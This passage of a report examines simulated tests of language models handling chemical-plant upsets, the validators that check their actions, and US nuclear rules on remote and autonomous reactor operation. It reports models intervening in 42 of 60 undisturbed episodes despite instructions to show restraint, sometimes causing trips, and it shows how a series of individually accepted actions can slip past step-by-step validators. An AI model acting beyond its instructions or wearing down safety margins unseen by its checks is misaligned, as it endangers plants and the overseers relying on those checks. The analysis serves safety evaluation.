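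Operators also need the right to stop the software without phoning a manager, as some did at Yokkaichi, and without first justifying the lost production. Stopping it has to leave the plant in a condition they can control. If the only alternative is a manual task nobody has performed for two years, the stop button gives operators little real authority.

A company can test whether its operators meet these conditions together by giving them wrong recommendations at unexpected times on a simulator, under a normal workload, and counting how often they prevent the consequences. To claim with 95 percent confidence that operators fail less than one time in ten, it would need 29 independent trials without a failure. If operators miss four in ten wrong recommendations, their review may still improve production, but the company should not count it as a protection layer.

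## Language models managing plant upsets: two simulated tests

The announcements about Borouge's trial do not report how often the software chose the right response to an upset. Two studies from 2026 measured this for language models, though only in simulation. In each, a general-purpose model did the operator's work during an upset. It read the plant's condition, named a likely cause and chose an action without needing human approval. The model could not move valves directly or disable a trip, and in most runs a validator checked its proposals before they took effect.

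The two studies differ on how much the validator mattered. When Alhazmi (2026) removed it in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, the plant stayed within its limits as often as before. In *OperAItor*, 7 of 20 fault scenarios stopped the plant when a small model was paired with one validator, and 15 did when the same model was paired with another. Official guidance, covered in a later section, advises against letting language models make safety decisions, so a company that wants to use one needs to know how far a validator can make up for the model's mistakes.

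### The Tennessee Eastman process

Since 1993, control researchers have used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation based on a real chemical process, as a benchmark. The simulated plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor that recycles gas and a stripper that purifies the liquid product. It has 41 measurements and 12 valves or other actuators. Without control loops, it drifts from its operating point. It trips if the reactor reaches a pressure of 3,000 kilopascals (30 bar) or a temperature of 175 °C, or if the reactor, separator or stripper becomes too full or too empty.

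An established control scheme for this plant supplements the basic loops with composition trims, which correct the mix of reactants entering the reactor, and override loops, which cut production as a limit approaches. Alhazmi, of the Saudi chemical company SABIC, compared the plant with both components off (basic control) and both on (advanced control). The language model supervised the plant under basic control and could switch on either component. In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) also base language-model operators on this kind of engineered control.

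The software calls the model when a new alarm sounds and every two hours, up to 12 times in an episode. Before each call, it converts the raw measurements into a summary. For every limit, the summary gives the remaining margin and the time until the plant would reach the limit on its present trend. It also lists active alarms, fully open valves and contradictory measurements, and includes a forecast of what happens if nobody acts. The model does not have to work out these quantities, whereas the crew at Texas City had to compare inflow and outflow across two screens.

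The model had no training for this plant and saw no worked examples. Its instructions ranked safety above equipment, continued operation, product quality and cost, in that order, and warned against interfering with disturbances that correct themselves. It could also test an action in a simulator before proposing it. At each call it returned one of 12 diagnosis labels and one action from a fixed list:

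- change one of nine setpoints, within set limits;
- switch on the composition trims or the override loops;
- start one of four prepared procedures, such as a staged 25 or 50 percent cut in production;
- do nothing;
- shut the plant down in an orderly way.

The validator first checked the size and frequency of the changes. For setpoint changes and the two components, it then simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It rejected an action that would cause a trip, make one happen more than six minutes earlier, or use up too much of the pressure or temperature margin. After a rejection, the model could revise its proposal once.

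In one episode, the feed composition changed and the reactor-pressure alarm sounded after 2.9 hours. The model simulated switching on the composition trims, correctly diagnosed the problem and proposed that action. The validator accepted the proposal, and the trims started three minutes later. The model then cut production and adjusted the reactor level, and the plant ran for the full 48 hours, whereas under basic control it tripped after about six.

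### Results of the 39 episodes

Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios, each with three different patterns of measurement noise, which makes 39 episodes. They test three abilities:

- **Leaving the plant alone.** In five scenarios, basic control copes with the disturbance by itself.
- **Preventing a trip.** In five scenarios, basic control always ends in a high-pressure trip, and advanced control always keeps the plant running.
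- **Following a new target.** In three scenarios, the requested change in product grade is larger than basic control can deliver.

An episode counted as a success if the plant ran for 48 hours without a trip or a shutdown:

| Supervisor | Successes out of 39 | Episodes in which it named the cause at least once | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (basic control) | 24 | – | – |
| Advanced control | 39 | – | – |
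| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 33 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 32 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 30 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 29 | $0.07 |

The main model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort, prevented all 15 trips that occurred under basic control. (A later section discusses how much 15 successes can prove.) The model was also more cautious than advanced control. In those 15 episodes, peak reactor pressure averaged 2,774 kilopascals, compared with 2,797 under advanced control, but the model ran one reactant feed about 19 percent lower. A plant would have to weigh the lost production against the slightly larger pressure margin.

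The prevented trips are weaker evidence of the model's reasoning than they seem, because Alhazmi chose scenarios in which advanced control always succeeds, so every dangerous upset had a remedy that the model could switch on. Alhazmi also wrote a fixed rule table that prevented the same 15 trips without a language model. The table cuts production when pressure is critical, switches on the two components when alarms persist, and adjusts setpoints when a vessel level is wrong.

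### What the diagnosis score means

The main model did better than the rule table at diagnosis. It named the cause in all 15 safety-critical episodes, while the rule table named it in two. But the rule table only reacts to alarms and was not designed to work out causes. A dedicated diagnosis program, such as a version of PRO-AID built for this plant, would have been a stronger baseline.

The scoring was also generous, since an episode counted as correct if the model gave the right label at any call. A program that picked one of the 12 labels at random at each of 12 calls would be scored correct in about 65 percent of episodes with one acceptable cause and about 89 percent of episodes with two. Guessing is unlikely to explain the main model's results, but Alhazmi reports that the final diagnoses were consistently less accurate than the score suggests. An operator sending a technician to a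 valve needs to know which of the model's successive answers to believe.

Better diagnosis also did not clearly lead to fewer trips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the cause in the fewest episodes but had no trips, probably because switching on the available protections worked even when the diagnosis was wrong. Diagnosis is more useful for deciding what to repair or for handling upsets that have no ready-made remedy, but the study did not test either.

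### A missing number in the summary

An episode could count as a success in the main table even if the plant made the wrong product. When asked to lower the product grade from 54 to 40 percent, with no other disturbance, the main model took no action in any of the three episodes. The grade ended 13.6 percentage points from its target, but the episodes counted as successes because nothing tripped.

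The summary had listed the grade and its setpoint side by side, but not the difference between them. When Alhazmi added the difference, which gave the model no new information, the model switched on the composition trims in all nine product-grade episodes, and the average error fell from 4.8 to 0.3 percentage points.

*OperAItor* had less success with adding information. It gave a small model more background, such as an operating manual and descriptions of the control loops, in six scenarios where the model had previously failed. The results did not consistently improve, and in several trials the model kept calling for more outflow from a drum that was already draining. The two tests used different models and plants, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a company preparing such a summary would do well to calculate the important comparisons itself and then test whether the model uses them.

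### Three trips and 42 needless interventions

Across the four model configurations there were 156 episodes and three trips.

Claude Sonnet-5 at low reasoning effort diagnosed a sticking valve when the real problem was the reactant mix. It switched on the override loops and made repeated setpoint changes until the stripper overfilled. At high effort, under identical conditions, the same model switched on the composition trims and cut production in stages, which kept the vessels within their limits. These two runs cannot show how much extra reasoning helps in general.

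GLM-5.2 caused a trip during a disturbance that basic control could handle without help. The feed composition was fluctuating randomly, and the reactor pressure was normal. The model diagnosed several faults at once, switched on both components, cut production and moved setpoints. The stripper drained to its low-level trip after 16.5 hours.

In another episode, GLM-5.2 correctly diagnosed a composition problem and switched on the trims. It then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which had not happened, and its later setpoint changes overfilled the stripper.

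The models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no intervention, despite the instruction to show restraint. Only one of the 42 ended in a trip, so most of the changes did little harm. But plants have many more mild disturbances than severe ones. Suppose that a plant has one upset a year that would cause a trip under basic control, and 50 mild disturbances. A supervisor that prevents the severe trip but causes a trip in one of every 60 mild disturbances would leave the plant with about 0.8 trips a year, compared with one without it. At GLM-5.2's rate of one in 15, there would be 3.3 trips a year, and the plant would be better off without the supervisor.

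Those rates are based on a single trip, and the other three configurations had none in 45 such episodes, so the true rates could be much lower. The example still shows why a company should test a supervisor mainly on ordinary days. *OperAItor* cannot provide this evidence, because all 20 of its scenarios contain a fault.

A validator could also check whether a correction is needed. When GLM-5.2 began to intervene in the random fluctuation, no measurement was approaching a limit. A rule that blocks setpoint changes unless an alarm is active or a margin is shrinking might have prevented the trip that followed, although Alhazmi did not test such a rule.

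### Removing the validator

To test whether the validator was responsible for the good results, Alhazmi repeated the 39 episodes with the main model twice, first without the six-hour simulation check and then without any validator. The plant stayed within its limits in every episode both times. In the original run, the simulation check had rejected nothing, and the simpler checks had rejected three proposals at or just beyond a fixed limit. Alhazmi concludes that the decisions were the model's own, and that the validator is an independent protection layer that the performance does not depend on.

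The first conclusion is well supported for this model and these scenarios. The second is doubtful because, although the simulation check may work perfectly, the run included no dangerous proposal for it to stop.

The test also left part of the protection in place. The model could still try its actions in the simulator before proposing them, and the validator uses that same simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an action is safe, the model may propose it and the validator may accept it, much as the drum's frozen transmitter gave a false reading to both the control loop and the alarm. This weakness appeared in the longer GLM-5.2 episodes, where the simulator did not include the actual disturbance and some actions it predicted to be safe later contributed to a trip.

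Alhazmi removed the validator only for the main model, which had the fewest rejections. The simple checks rejected 10 proposals from the low-effort version, 13 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 27 from GLM-5.2, and the effects of carrying out those proposals are unknown.

### OperAItor's plant and its 20 faults

*OperAItor*, published in November 2026 by two researchers at Imperial College London, describes a test that was harder in some ways. The simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone, a common solvent, with hydrogen as a by-product. A heated reactor feeds a distillation column that produces about four tonnes of acetone an hour. No such plant exists, and the researchers altered the reaction so it could run in liquid at about 63 °C.

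The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and five pumps, each with a spare. Separately from these, 11 automatic safety functions act when a pressure, temperature or level reaches its limit, and six of them stop the plant. The language model cannot change or bypass any of the 11.

The 20 scenarios use ten faults, including stopped pumps, a leaking drum, lost cooling, a stuck heater and a false pressure reading. Ten scenarios have one fault, seven have two and three have three. In scenarios that would stop the unattended plant, the faults last at least ten minutes past the point when it would have stopped, then disappear. The model therefore has to keep the plant running until the faults end, as an operator might while waiting for a technician.

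Statistical monitoring of the kind described earlier detects the fault, and another program suggests causes. The language model can then issue up to three commands at a time. It can change setpoints or the feed rate, start a spare pump, or use equipment such as emergency cooling.

### Five ways to check an action

The researchers compared five arrangements. If a check rejected a proposal, the model could try again, up to four times in all.

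| Arrangement | What a proposal must pass |
|---|---|
| No validation | the command exists and is within its permitted range |
| Language-model judge | the same language model, in a second call, reviews the proposal |
| Digital twin | a 30-minute simulation predicts that the plan restores normal operation, or at least improves on doing nothing |
| Deterministic checks | fixed rules on evidence, hazard, authority and procedure |
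| Deterministic checks plus simulation | the same rules, then a 30-minute simulation of the plant's margins |

The deterministic checks come from a framework that the two *OperAItor* researchers developed with the company Refiant. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a correct diagnosis does not make an action acceptable. A model might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling but propose a response that relies on a suspect flow meter, exceeds its authority or comes too late. A model that cannot identify the cause may still be right to hold the plant steady and call for help.

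The model must therefore submit a record with each proposal, stating the evidence, the hazard and the steps already taken. Readings and other facts from a trusted log count as evidence under the rules, but the model's own diagnosis does not. Opening the reactor's emergency vent, for example, requires evidence of a pressure problem and a plan for recovery. One failed check disqualifies the proposal. People still write the rules, and Misra and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong rule or an incomplete procedure produces a misleading verdict.

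### What the checks changed

Without any model, 18 of the 20 scenarios stopped the plant. With one, the number of stops was:

| Model | No validation | Language-model judge | Digital twin | Deterministic checks | Checks plus simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions only at new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, decisions only at new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
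| Mistral 7B, decisions only at new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, decisions only at new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

When the models made decisions only at new events, the three stronger ones had seven stops each without validation and five to eight with it. The researchers ran each combination once, and language models can answer differently each time, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. The study also converts stops into money, but about 90 percent of the estimated loss without a model comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so these figures provide little information beyond the number of stops.

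Validation made a larger difference when GPT-5 nano could act again every five minutes while the fault lasted. Its stops fell from nine without validation to five with the digital twin or the deterministic checks. This may be because acting repeatedly gave the model more chances to do harm, but the two sets of GPT-5 nano runs also differed in diagnosis method and in the feedback after a rejection.

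Deterministic checks had the largest effect on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with about three billion parameters, reducing its stops from 13 to 7. Most of this improvement probably came from the four scenarios with a single failed pump. The model did nothing in these scenarios without the checks, but with them it started the spare pump within 2.5 minutes of the fault. Blocking bad actions was therefore probably not the main reason for the improvement. Filling in the required record, or reading the reasons for a rejection, may have led the model to a usable command.

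The language-model judge was the least reliable check. It increased stops from 13 to 15 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 9 to 11 for GPT-5 nano with repeated decisions. It let through some harmful actions and, for GPT-5 nano at least, rejected useful ones. The judge is the same model that proposed the action, so it may well repeat the same mistake.

The simpler checks can miss mistakes like one made during a drum leak. When the drum began to lose liquid, GPT-5 nano without validation lowered the drum's level setpoint. The command was within its permitted range, but it made the control loop withdraw more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes with no model. With the digital twin, the plant instead cut the feed rate and raised a temperature setpoint, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

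In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026), language models proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70 percent of runs, depending on the scenario. Fixed checks covered two types of invalid proposal, commands that contradict the piping diagram and actions on a forbidden list, and caught every one. Lowering a level setpoint is normally neither, so catching that mistake requires either a rule written for leaking drums or a prediction of what the plant will do.

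### Four faults that no single action could fix

Four *OperAItor* scenarios involve a loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns vapour from the top of the column back into liquid. When the condenser's effectiveness falls to 20 percent, much less vapour condenses, so the column pressure rises and the drum below the condenser runs low on liquid. If this is the only fault, the unattended plant stops about 13 minutes later.

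None of the single actions the researchers tested in simulation kept the plant within its limits. These included starting spare pumps, changing the feed rate, opening the emergency vent, using emergency cooling and changing the column's temperature setpoints. A combination of actions or extra cooling equipment might have worked, but the study did not establish that either would. In these cases, the correct response under the deterministic framework is to hand the problem to a person.

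The main results of both studies give no credit for shutting the plant down. The live model had no command to shut the plant down or call an operator, and every plant stop counted against it. Alhazmi's study allowed an orderly shutdown but counted it as a failure, and no model chose one. Both studies therefore measure how well a model keeps a plant running, not whether it recognises when the plant should stop. The Texas City operators kept going when stopping the feed would have been safer, so that judgement is worth testing. A test could mix recoverable and unrecoverable upsets and score an early, orderly shutdown as a success when the upset is unrecoverable.

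If nothing could have prevented a stop in the four cooling-loss scenarios, the lowest possible count was four stops, and the best result was five. Most models also had difficulty with three scenarios involving a leaking drum. Most arrangements of the stronger models recorded seven stops, which matches the total number of these difficult scenarios. The available remedies may have limited those models more than the validator did.

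### Why the validator mattered more in one study

The two studies' findings are more consistent than their headline results suggest. Alhazmi removed the validator only from a strong model, and in *OperAItor* most validators also made little difference to the three stronger models when they acted only at new events. Validators most clearly helped the weakest model. A company may therefore need a good model more than a good validator, but it would still need a way to know whether the model is good enough for upsets nobody has tested.

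The available actions also differed. On the Tennessee Eastman plant, switching on a component that engineers had already designed and tuned resolved every dangerous upset. A spare pump offers a similarly simple remedy in *OperAItor*, and the models generally handled failed pumps well. The leaking drum had no such remedy. The model had to choose a suitable combination of feed rate and temperature, which left more possible errors for validators to catch, including plausible choices that could make matters worse.

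Neither study's validators check the combined effect of a series of actions. All three trips on the Tennessee Eastman plant followed several actions, each of which the validator had accepted. *OperAItor* describes a similar case in which a hydrogen vent lost capacity and GPT-5 nano, running without validation, repeatedly cut the feed rate and changed the pressure setpoint. The plant kept running through the fault but stopped after the vent had recovered, because these changes had depleted a drum elsewhere.

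The rule that *OperAItor* uses for its simulated margins shows how this can happen. The margin is 1 at normal operation and 0 at the trip limit. The validator rejects an action that would cross the limit, or that would leave the lowest margin more than 0.2 below what it would be without the action. Suppose that each of five actions costs 0.18:

| Action | Margin without the action | Margin with it | Verdict |
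|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | accepted |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.64 | accepted |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.46 | accepted |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.28 | accepted |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.10 | accepted |

An ordinary disturbance that causes a loss of 0.15 would now trip the plant, although the plant could easily have absorbed it at the start. Postponed maintenance tests add up in the same way. The remedy is also similar. The validator should compare the plant's current condition with its condition at the start of the episode as well as a moment ago. If the total permitted loss were 0.4, the validator would reject the third action.

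A rescue sometimes has to use up that much margin, so the third action should be referred to an operator rather than blocked. To judge it, the operator needs to see the whole sequence and the original margin. An operator who sees only the latest proposal will miss the cumulative loss of margin, as the validator does.

Alhazmi's validator also had no margin limit for vessel levels. It limited how much pressure and temperature margin an action could use, but it checked levels only by predicting whether the plant would trip within six hours. The stripper level triggered all three trips. A margin for levels might have stopped some of the actions sooner, although a validator whose simulator does not include the real disturbance could still have missed them.

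### Time, sensors and operators

In *OperAItor*, the simulated plant stood still while the model and the validator worked. On a real plant the delay would matter. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the unattended plant stopped 6.9 minutes later, and the monitor needed about two minutes to confirm such a fault. That leaves roughly 290 seconds for deciding, acting and waiting for the plant to respond. The average decision took:

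| Model | No validation | Deterministic checks | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 8 seconds | 28 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Qwen3 8B | 66 seconds | 219 seconds | 336 seconds |
| Mistral 7B | 76 seconds | 196 seconds | 405 seconds |

In the digital twin test, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B would on average have answered too late. Both ran on local hardware, and a faster computer would help, but a validator that works only if the plant is paused cannot protect it. Alhazmi let the simulated plant run for three minutes after each decision, regardless of how long the model took to respond. This is more realistic, but it does not test what happens when a remote service is slow or unavailable.

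*OperAItor*'s digital twin was also an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its current faults. No operating company has such a copy, so the results with simulation are the best this kind of check could achieve. A twin with the wrong leak rate might make a harmful action look safe.

Alhazmi injected no sensor or valve faults, so a model that fails to recognise a frozen transmitter could still have scored 39 out of 39. Five of the *OperAItor* scenarios include a pressure reading that is 1.2 bar too low. In both studies, however, the automatic trips used the simulated plant's true condition, which no real trip can do. A fault like the one in the drum, where one bad instrument disables several layers, therefore could not have affected the trips.

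Neither study compared the models with human operators. Since a short rule table prevented the same trips as the best model on the Tennessee Eastman plant, operators with a clear summary and a written instruction might do equally well. *OperAItor* suggests running operators and models on the same scenarios with the same information and time limits. Such a test should also include operators who supervise the model, because a company may well keep a person in that role, and the pair could do better or worse than either alone.

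Neither study claims a safety integrity level. Alhazmi disclaims any formal guarantee, and Misra and colleagues state that a good result under their checks is neither a safety certification nor permission to deploy. In a LOPA, a language-model supervisor would be subject to the same cap on credit as ordinary control, as Yokogawa's learned controllers are. The analysis would also have to include the supervisor's own mistakes as a possible cause of accidents and give their frequency, which cannot be estimated from either study.

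## United States reactor rules for operation without operator action

In both simulated tests, a language model acted during a plant upset without a person's approval. The long-standing American rules for power reactors almost entirely prohibit this. Only operators licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may handle the controls, and one of them must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Staff may use other equipment that could change the reactor's power only with that operator's knowledge and consent.

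In 2026 the NRC adopted Part 53, a new set of regulations with lighter operator requirements for reactors that stay safe even if nobody acts. It also proposed Part 57, for very small reactors that companies might run remotely or autonomously.

### Licensed operators and Three Mile Island

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fission products in its fuel continue to decay. Large water-cooled reactors need water, and usually pumps and valves, to remove this heat, and their accident plans rely on people to start or realign some of the equipment. The operators are therefore one of the plant's protection layers, and Congress has required them to hold licences since the 1950s. According to Boring (2023), in *Human Factors for Advanced Reactors*, several licensed operators work together in a main control room under a shift supervisor, with support from field workers elsewhere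 in the plant, and this arrangement has hardly changed since commercial nuclear power began.

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down automatically, as designed, but an open relief valve failed to close. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the tank whose level the operators were watching, so they concluded that the system was too full. They cut back the emergency cooling water, which had started automatically, and about half the core melted.

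The NRC responded with requirements now in section 50.34(f) of its regulations. Control-room designs must reflect current knowledge of human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and make mistakes when they use equipment. Operators must have a display of the main safety measurements, a direct indication of whether relief valves are open, and an automatic indication when a safety system is bypassed. Under a 1983 rule, a single running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on shift, with a senior operator in the control room at all times.

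HFES, the American professional society for human-factors specialists, wants the NRC to keep the section 50.34(f) requirements, individual operator licences, the training rules and the fitness-for-duty rules, which cover drugs, alcohol and fatigue. HFES also supported Part 53 before the NRC adopted it.

### The two classes in Part 53

Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. It applies to commercial reactors of any type and divides them by whether their safety depends on a person acting. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), both psychologists at the NRC, explain the two categories in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*. An interaction-dependent-mitigation facility may need its operators to act to limit an accident, while a self-reliant-mitigation facility can limit one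 without them.

A plant counts as self-reliant only if the NRC determines, when it approves the operating licence, that the design meets five criteria. The final text, in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, amounts to this:

- The plant meets the rule's safety criteria without credit for any human action to limit an accident.
- The risk assessment also gives acceptable results without human action.
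- The designers' division of tasks between people and machines leaves no function required for safety to a credited human action.
- The plant's response relies only on features that credible human errors cannot disable and that nobody would credibly have to operate by hand if equipment failed.
- The accident analysis identifies no important human action that the plant needs for defence in depth, which means having several independent layers so that safety never rests on one alone.

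Most of these criteria deal with an operator who does nothing. The criterion on human error also deals with one who does the wrong thing, as the crew at Three Mile Island did. Its wording is not limited to the control room, so a technician's mistake during maintenance could presumably count too. Some illustrative designs show how the criteria might divide real plants:

| Design | Likely class | Reason |
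|---|---|---|
| Air cools the reactor through its walls, and nobody can block the flow | self-reliant | no human action needed, and no human error disables the cooling |
| The same reactor, but a worker could leave a cover over the air duct | interaction-dependent | a credible error disables the cooling |
| An operator must start a spare pump if the first one fails | interaction-dependent | safety relies on a human action |
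| The reactor meets every limit by itself, but analysts count on a manual shutdown in case their calculations are wrong | interaction-dependent | defence in depth relies on a human action |
| Software starts the spare pump | depends on the design | self-reliant only if nobody has to step in when the software or its sensors fail |

The last row shows a limit of the classification. The five criteria concern whether safety depends on a person, so a plant could meet them with thick walls and natural air flow or with a computer and a pump. Other parts of the safety case must establish whether the computer is reliable enough.

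A plant's class determines its rules for staffing and operator licensing. Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 53* lists the sections that govern individual licences at an interaction-dependent plant, including medical requirements, examinations and licence renewal. At a self-reliant plant, a shorter set of sections replaces these and provides for "generally licensed" operators. A general licence is a permission that a regulation gives to everyone who meets its conditions, so these operators do not apply to the NRC for individual licences.

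Crews may also be smaller. In a 2025 document that predates the final rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected that some microreactors would need very few operator actions and that one person might run several reactors.

Both classes must still follow the human-factors principles that the NRC introduced after Three Mile Island. Part 53 applies them wherever people perform safety or emergency functions or help keep those functions available, which could include a maintenance workshop. Draft staff guidance in the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* concentrates the agency's review on matters that are important for safety and likely to make human tasks difficult. Morrow and Hughes Green add that the depth of the review also depends on how novel the design is, so the NRC might still closely review a plant that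 relies little on operators if it has an unusual remote-control arrangement.

Plants in the self-reliant class face lighter requirements, so applicants have a reason to argue that no human action is important. The NRC's reviewers have to test that argument, particularly for defence in depth, where the answer depends more on judgement than on a calculated dose.

### The Part 57 proposal

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, published on 1 May 2026, would allow companies to license many identical reactors quickly, each producing from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. The NRC hopes to issue operating licences within 6 to 12 months of accepting a complete application.

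The proposal has no fixed definition of a microreactor. According to Power Magazine, a design qualifies if it stays within limits on accident consequences and fuel mass. To check the consequences, the applicant assumes a severe accident, estimates how much radioactive material would escape, and compares the resulting dose with the limit. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* also lists required design attributes, such as the ability to control power, shut down, remove heat and retain radioactive material.

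The proposal distinguishes three arrangements that people often confuse. Under remote monitoring, staff outside the site boundary watch the plant's data but take none of the actions on the reactor that protect the public. Under remote operation, staff command and control the reactor from outside the boundary. Under autonomous operation, the reactor performs its functions "without reliance on human intervention, external command, or active control system input".

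Read literally, this last definition covers reactors that rely on physics for safety and excludes those run by software, such as a reactor using Argonne's reference governor, which works through the control system at every step. Argonne uses "autonomy" to mean nearly the opposite, that a machine exercises judgement. The NRC may have meant only that the reactor must not need operator commands, since its discussion of the definition also mentions active equipment. The final rule should make clear which meaning applies, because otherwise two applicants could claim autonomous operation for very different reactors.

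An autonomous reactor would still need people to handle fuel, maintain equipment, guard the site and respond to emergencies. Power Magazine reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh described such reactors as "inherently safe, but not inherently ignored". Security and emergency response could rely on data from remote monitoring, which would have to be accurate and timely even if nobody outside the site could move a control rod. A design feature, a person or a combination of the two could perform a safety function such as shutdown, as long as the safety analysis supports the choice.

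These people would be supervised less closely than those at a large reactor. Under the proposal, operators would have general licences, and no full-time NRC inspector is expected on site. A company could write its own fitness-for-duty programme if the reactor stayed within the accident dose limit without operator action, or if no credible operator or maintenance error could push it past the limit. According to the wording of the NRC's summary, either condition is enough, whereas Part 53 requires a self-reliant plant to be protected against both inaction and error.

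### Status and comments

Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in early December 2026. A presidential order had set 23 November as the deadline for the final rule, and in March the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank, listed a planned publication date of 16 September. But on 1 September, its *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker for Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) showed no final version under White House review, which had taken 56 days for the proposal. At the start of December, *Up & Atom*, a blog by the law firm Morgan Lewis, listed other final NRC rules from October and November, but not Part 57.

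Several companies and organisations had asked the NRC for a rule like this. They argued that it should license microreactors much as it licenses research reactors if they could cause only a low dose at the site boundary, so that the requirements match the risk. The NRC estimates that the rule would save it and the industry between 3.76 and 11.84 billion dollars, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. It asked specifically for comments on remote and autonomous operation, and its staff presented the proposal at a public meeting on 20 May.

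The best-documented objections to faster licensing concern an October rule that lets applicants reuse safety data from government reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared weaker independent review and lower safety standards. The NRC replied that its reviews would stay independent and that its safety requirements had not changed.

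NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. This problem affects Part 57 more directly, because reviewers need experience to check a claim that no human action matters, and a 6-to-12-month review gives them little time to gain it.

### Research on remote and autonomous operation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is still working out how to review these arrangements. Its *Research Information Letters* (2026) lists a report on remote operation (RIL 2026-01, 13 April) and another on autonomous operation (RIL 2026-02, 1 May). Judging by their titles, the first already recommends guidance, while the second describes the topic and assesses what technical basis the NRC still needs. A further letter, on dividing functions between people and machines, had no publication date by late August.

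Morrow and Hughes Green say that RIL 2026-01 covers central control facilities and hybrid arrangements, in which staff on and off site share the work. RIL 2026-02 defines "autonomy" and "autonomous operations" and examines how more autonomy changes the guidance reviewers need. *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, an earlier paper by Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues, gives possible economies of scale as the commercial motive for remote operation.

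Remote operators cannot hear or feel a pump running roughly, so they depend entirely on the display. Someone who supervises several reactors may act on the wrong one. If the division of authority between the site and the control centre is unclear, staff may hesitate or give conflicting commands. The communication system also has to support operators during abnormal events, cyber disruption and partial loss of the connection. Much of the experience behind these warnings comes from aviation, shipping, offshore energy and spaceflight. The PUR-1 test described earlier provides little evidence about managing an accident from a distance.

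### Losing the connection at two reactors

Suppose two reactors each produce 10 megawatts of heat, and staff supervise both from a centre 500 kilometres away. At 2:00 a.m. the connection fails. At 2:05 the fan that circulates the coolant gas stops. All figures in this example are illustrative.

The first reactor contains 20 tonnes of graphite. As its fuel gets hotter, the chain reaction dies down by itself. Decay heat then averages about 200 kilowatts, or 0.2 megajoules a second, over the first hour. It takes about 34 megajoules to warm this much hot graphite by one degree, so even if no heat escaped,

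temperature rise in the first hour = 0.2 × 3,600 ÷ 34 ≈ 21 degrees.

Over the first day, decay heat averages about 75 kilowatts. If the walls pass 60 kilowatts to the surrounding air, the graphite warms by about 38 degrees that day. If the fuel can tolerate several hundred degrees more, the company has days to restore the connection or send a team. Some reactors of this kind can restart their chain reaction as they cool, so a person or an automatic device still has to insert the control rods eventually, though this can wait until after the first night.

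The second reactor has a small metal core that takes only 1 megajoule to warm by one degree. At full power without flow, it would heat up by 10 degrees a second, so a trip has to stop the chain reaction almost at once. Decay heat then warms the core by about 12 degrees a minute. If 300 degrees of margin remain, an operator or an automatic system has to restore cooling within 25 minutes, and probably sooner because decay heat is greatest just after shutdown.

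Software on site is supposed to detect the stopped fan and start a spare. If it does, both reactors stay safe overnight, and their records of human intervention would not differ. But if the flow transmitter has frozen at its normal reading, the software may leave the spare fan off. A trip with its own thermometer still stops the chain reaction, but it does not remove the decay heat. The remote operators cannot help because they have no connection.

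The second reactor therefore needs either a person on site who can start the spare fan in time or a separate automatic system that starts it using its own sensor. If it relies on the person, it is interaction-dependent under Part 53. With the separate system, it might qualify as self-reliant. The diagnosis software would then be part of the ordinary control system and could fail without endangering the core.

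The company also must not assume that the connection and the reactor fail independently, because a storm or power failure may cause both to fail. Suppose the connection is down 1 percent of the time and the reactor has one upset a year. If the two were independent, they would coincide once in 100 years. If one upset in five has a shared cause, they coincide about once in five years.

The second reactor could be set to shut down automatically whenever the connection has been lost for, say, ten minutes, while its cooling still works. This would cause needless shutdowns after many harmless outages, which matters at an isolated settlement that depends on the reactor for heat and light in winter. The first reactor can safely keep running for longer, although its security staff may have lost their view of the site.

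### Operators who rarely act

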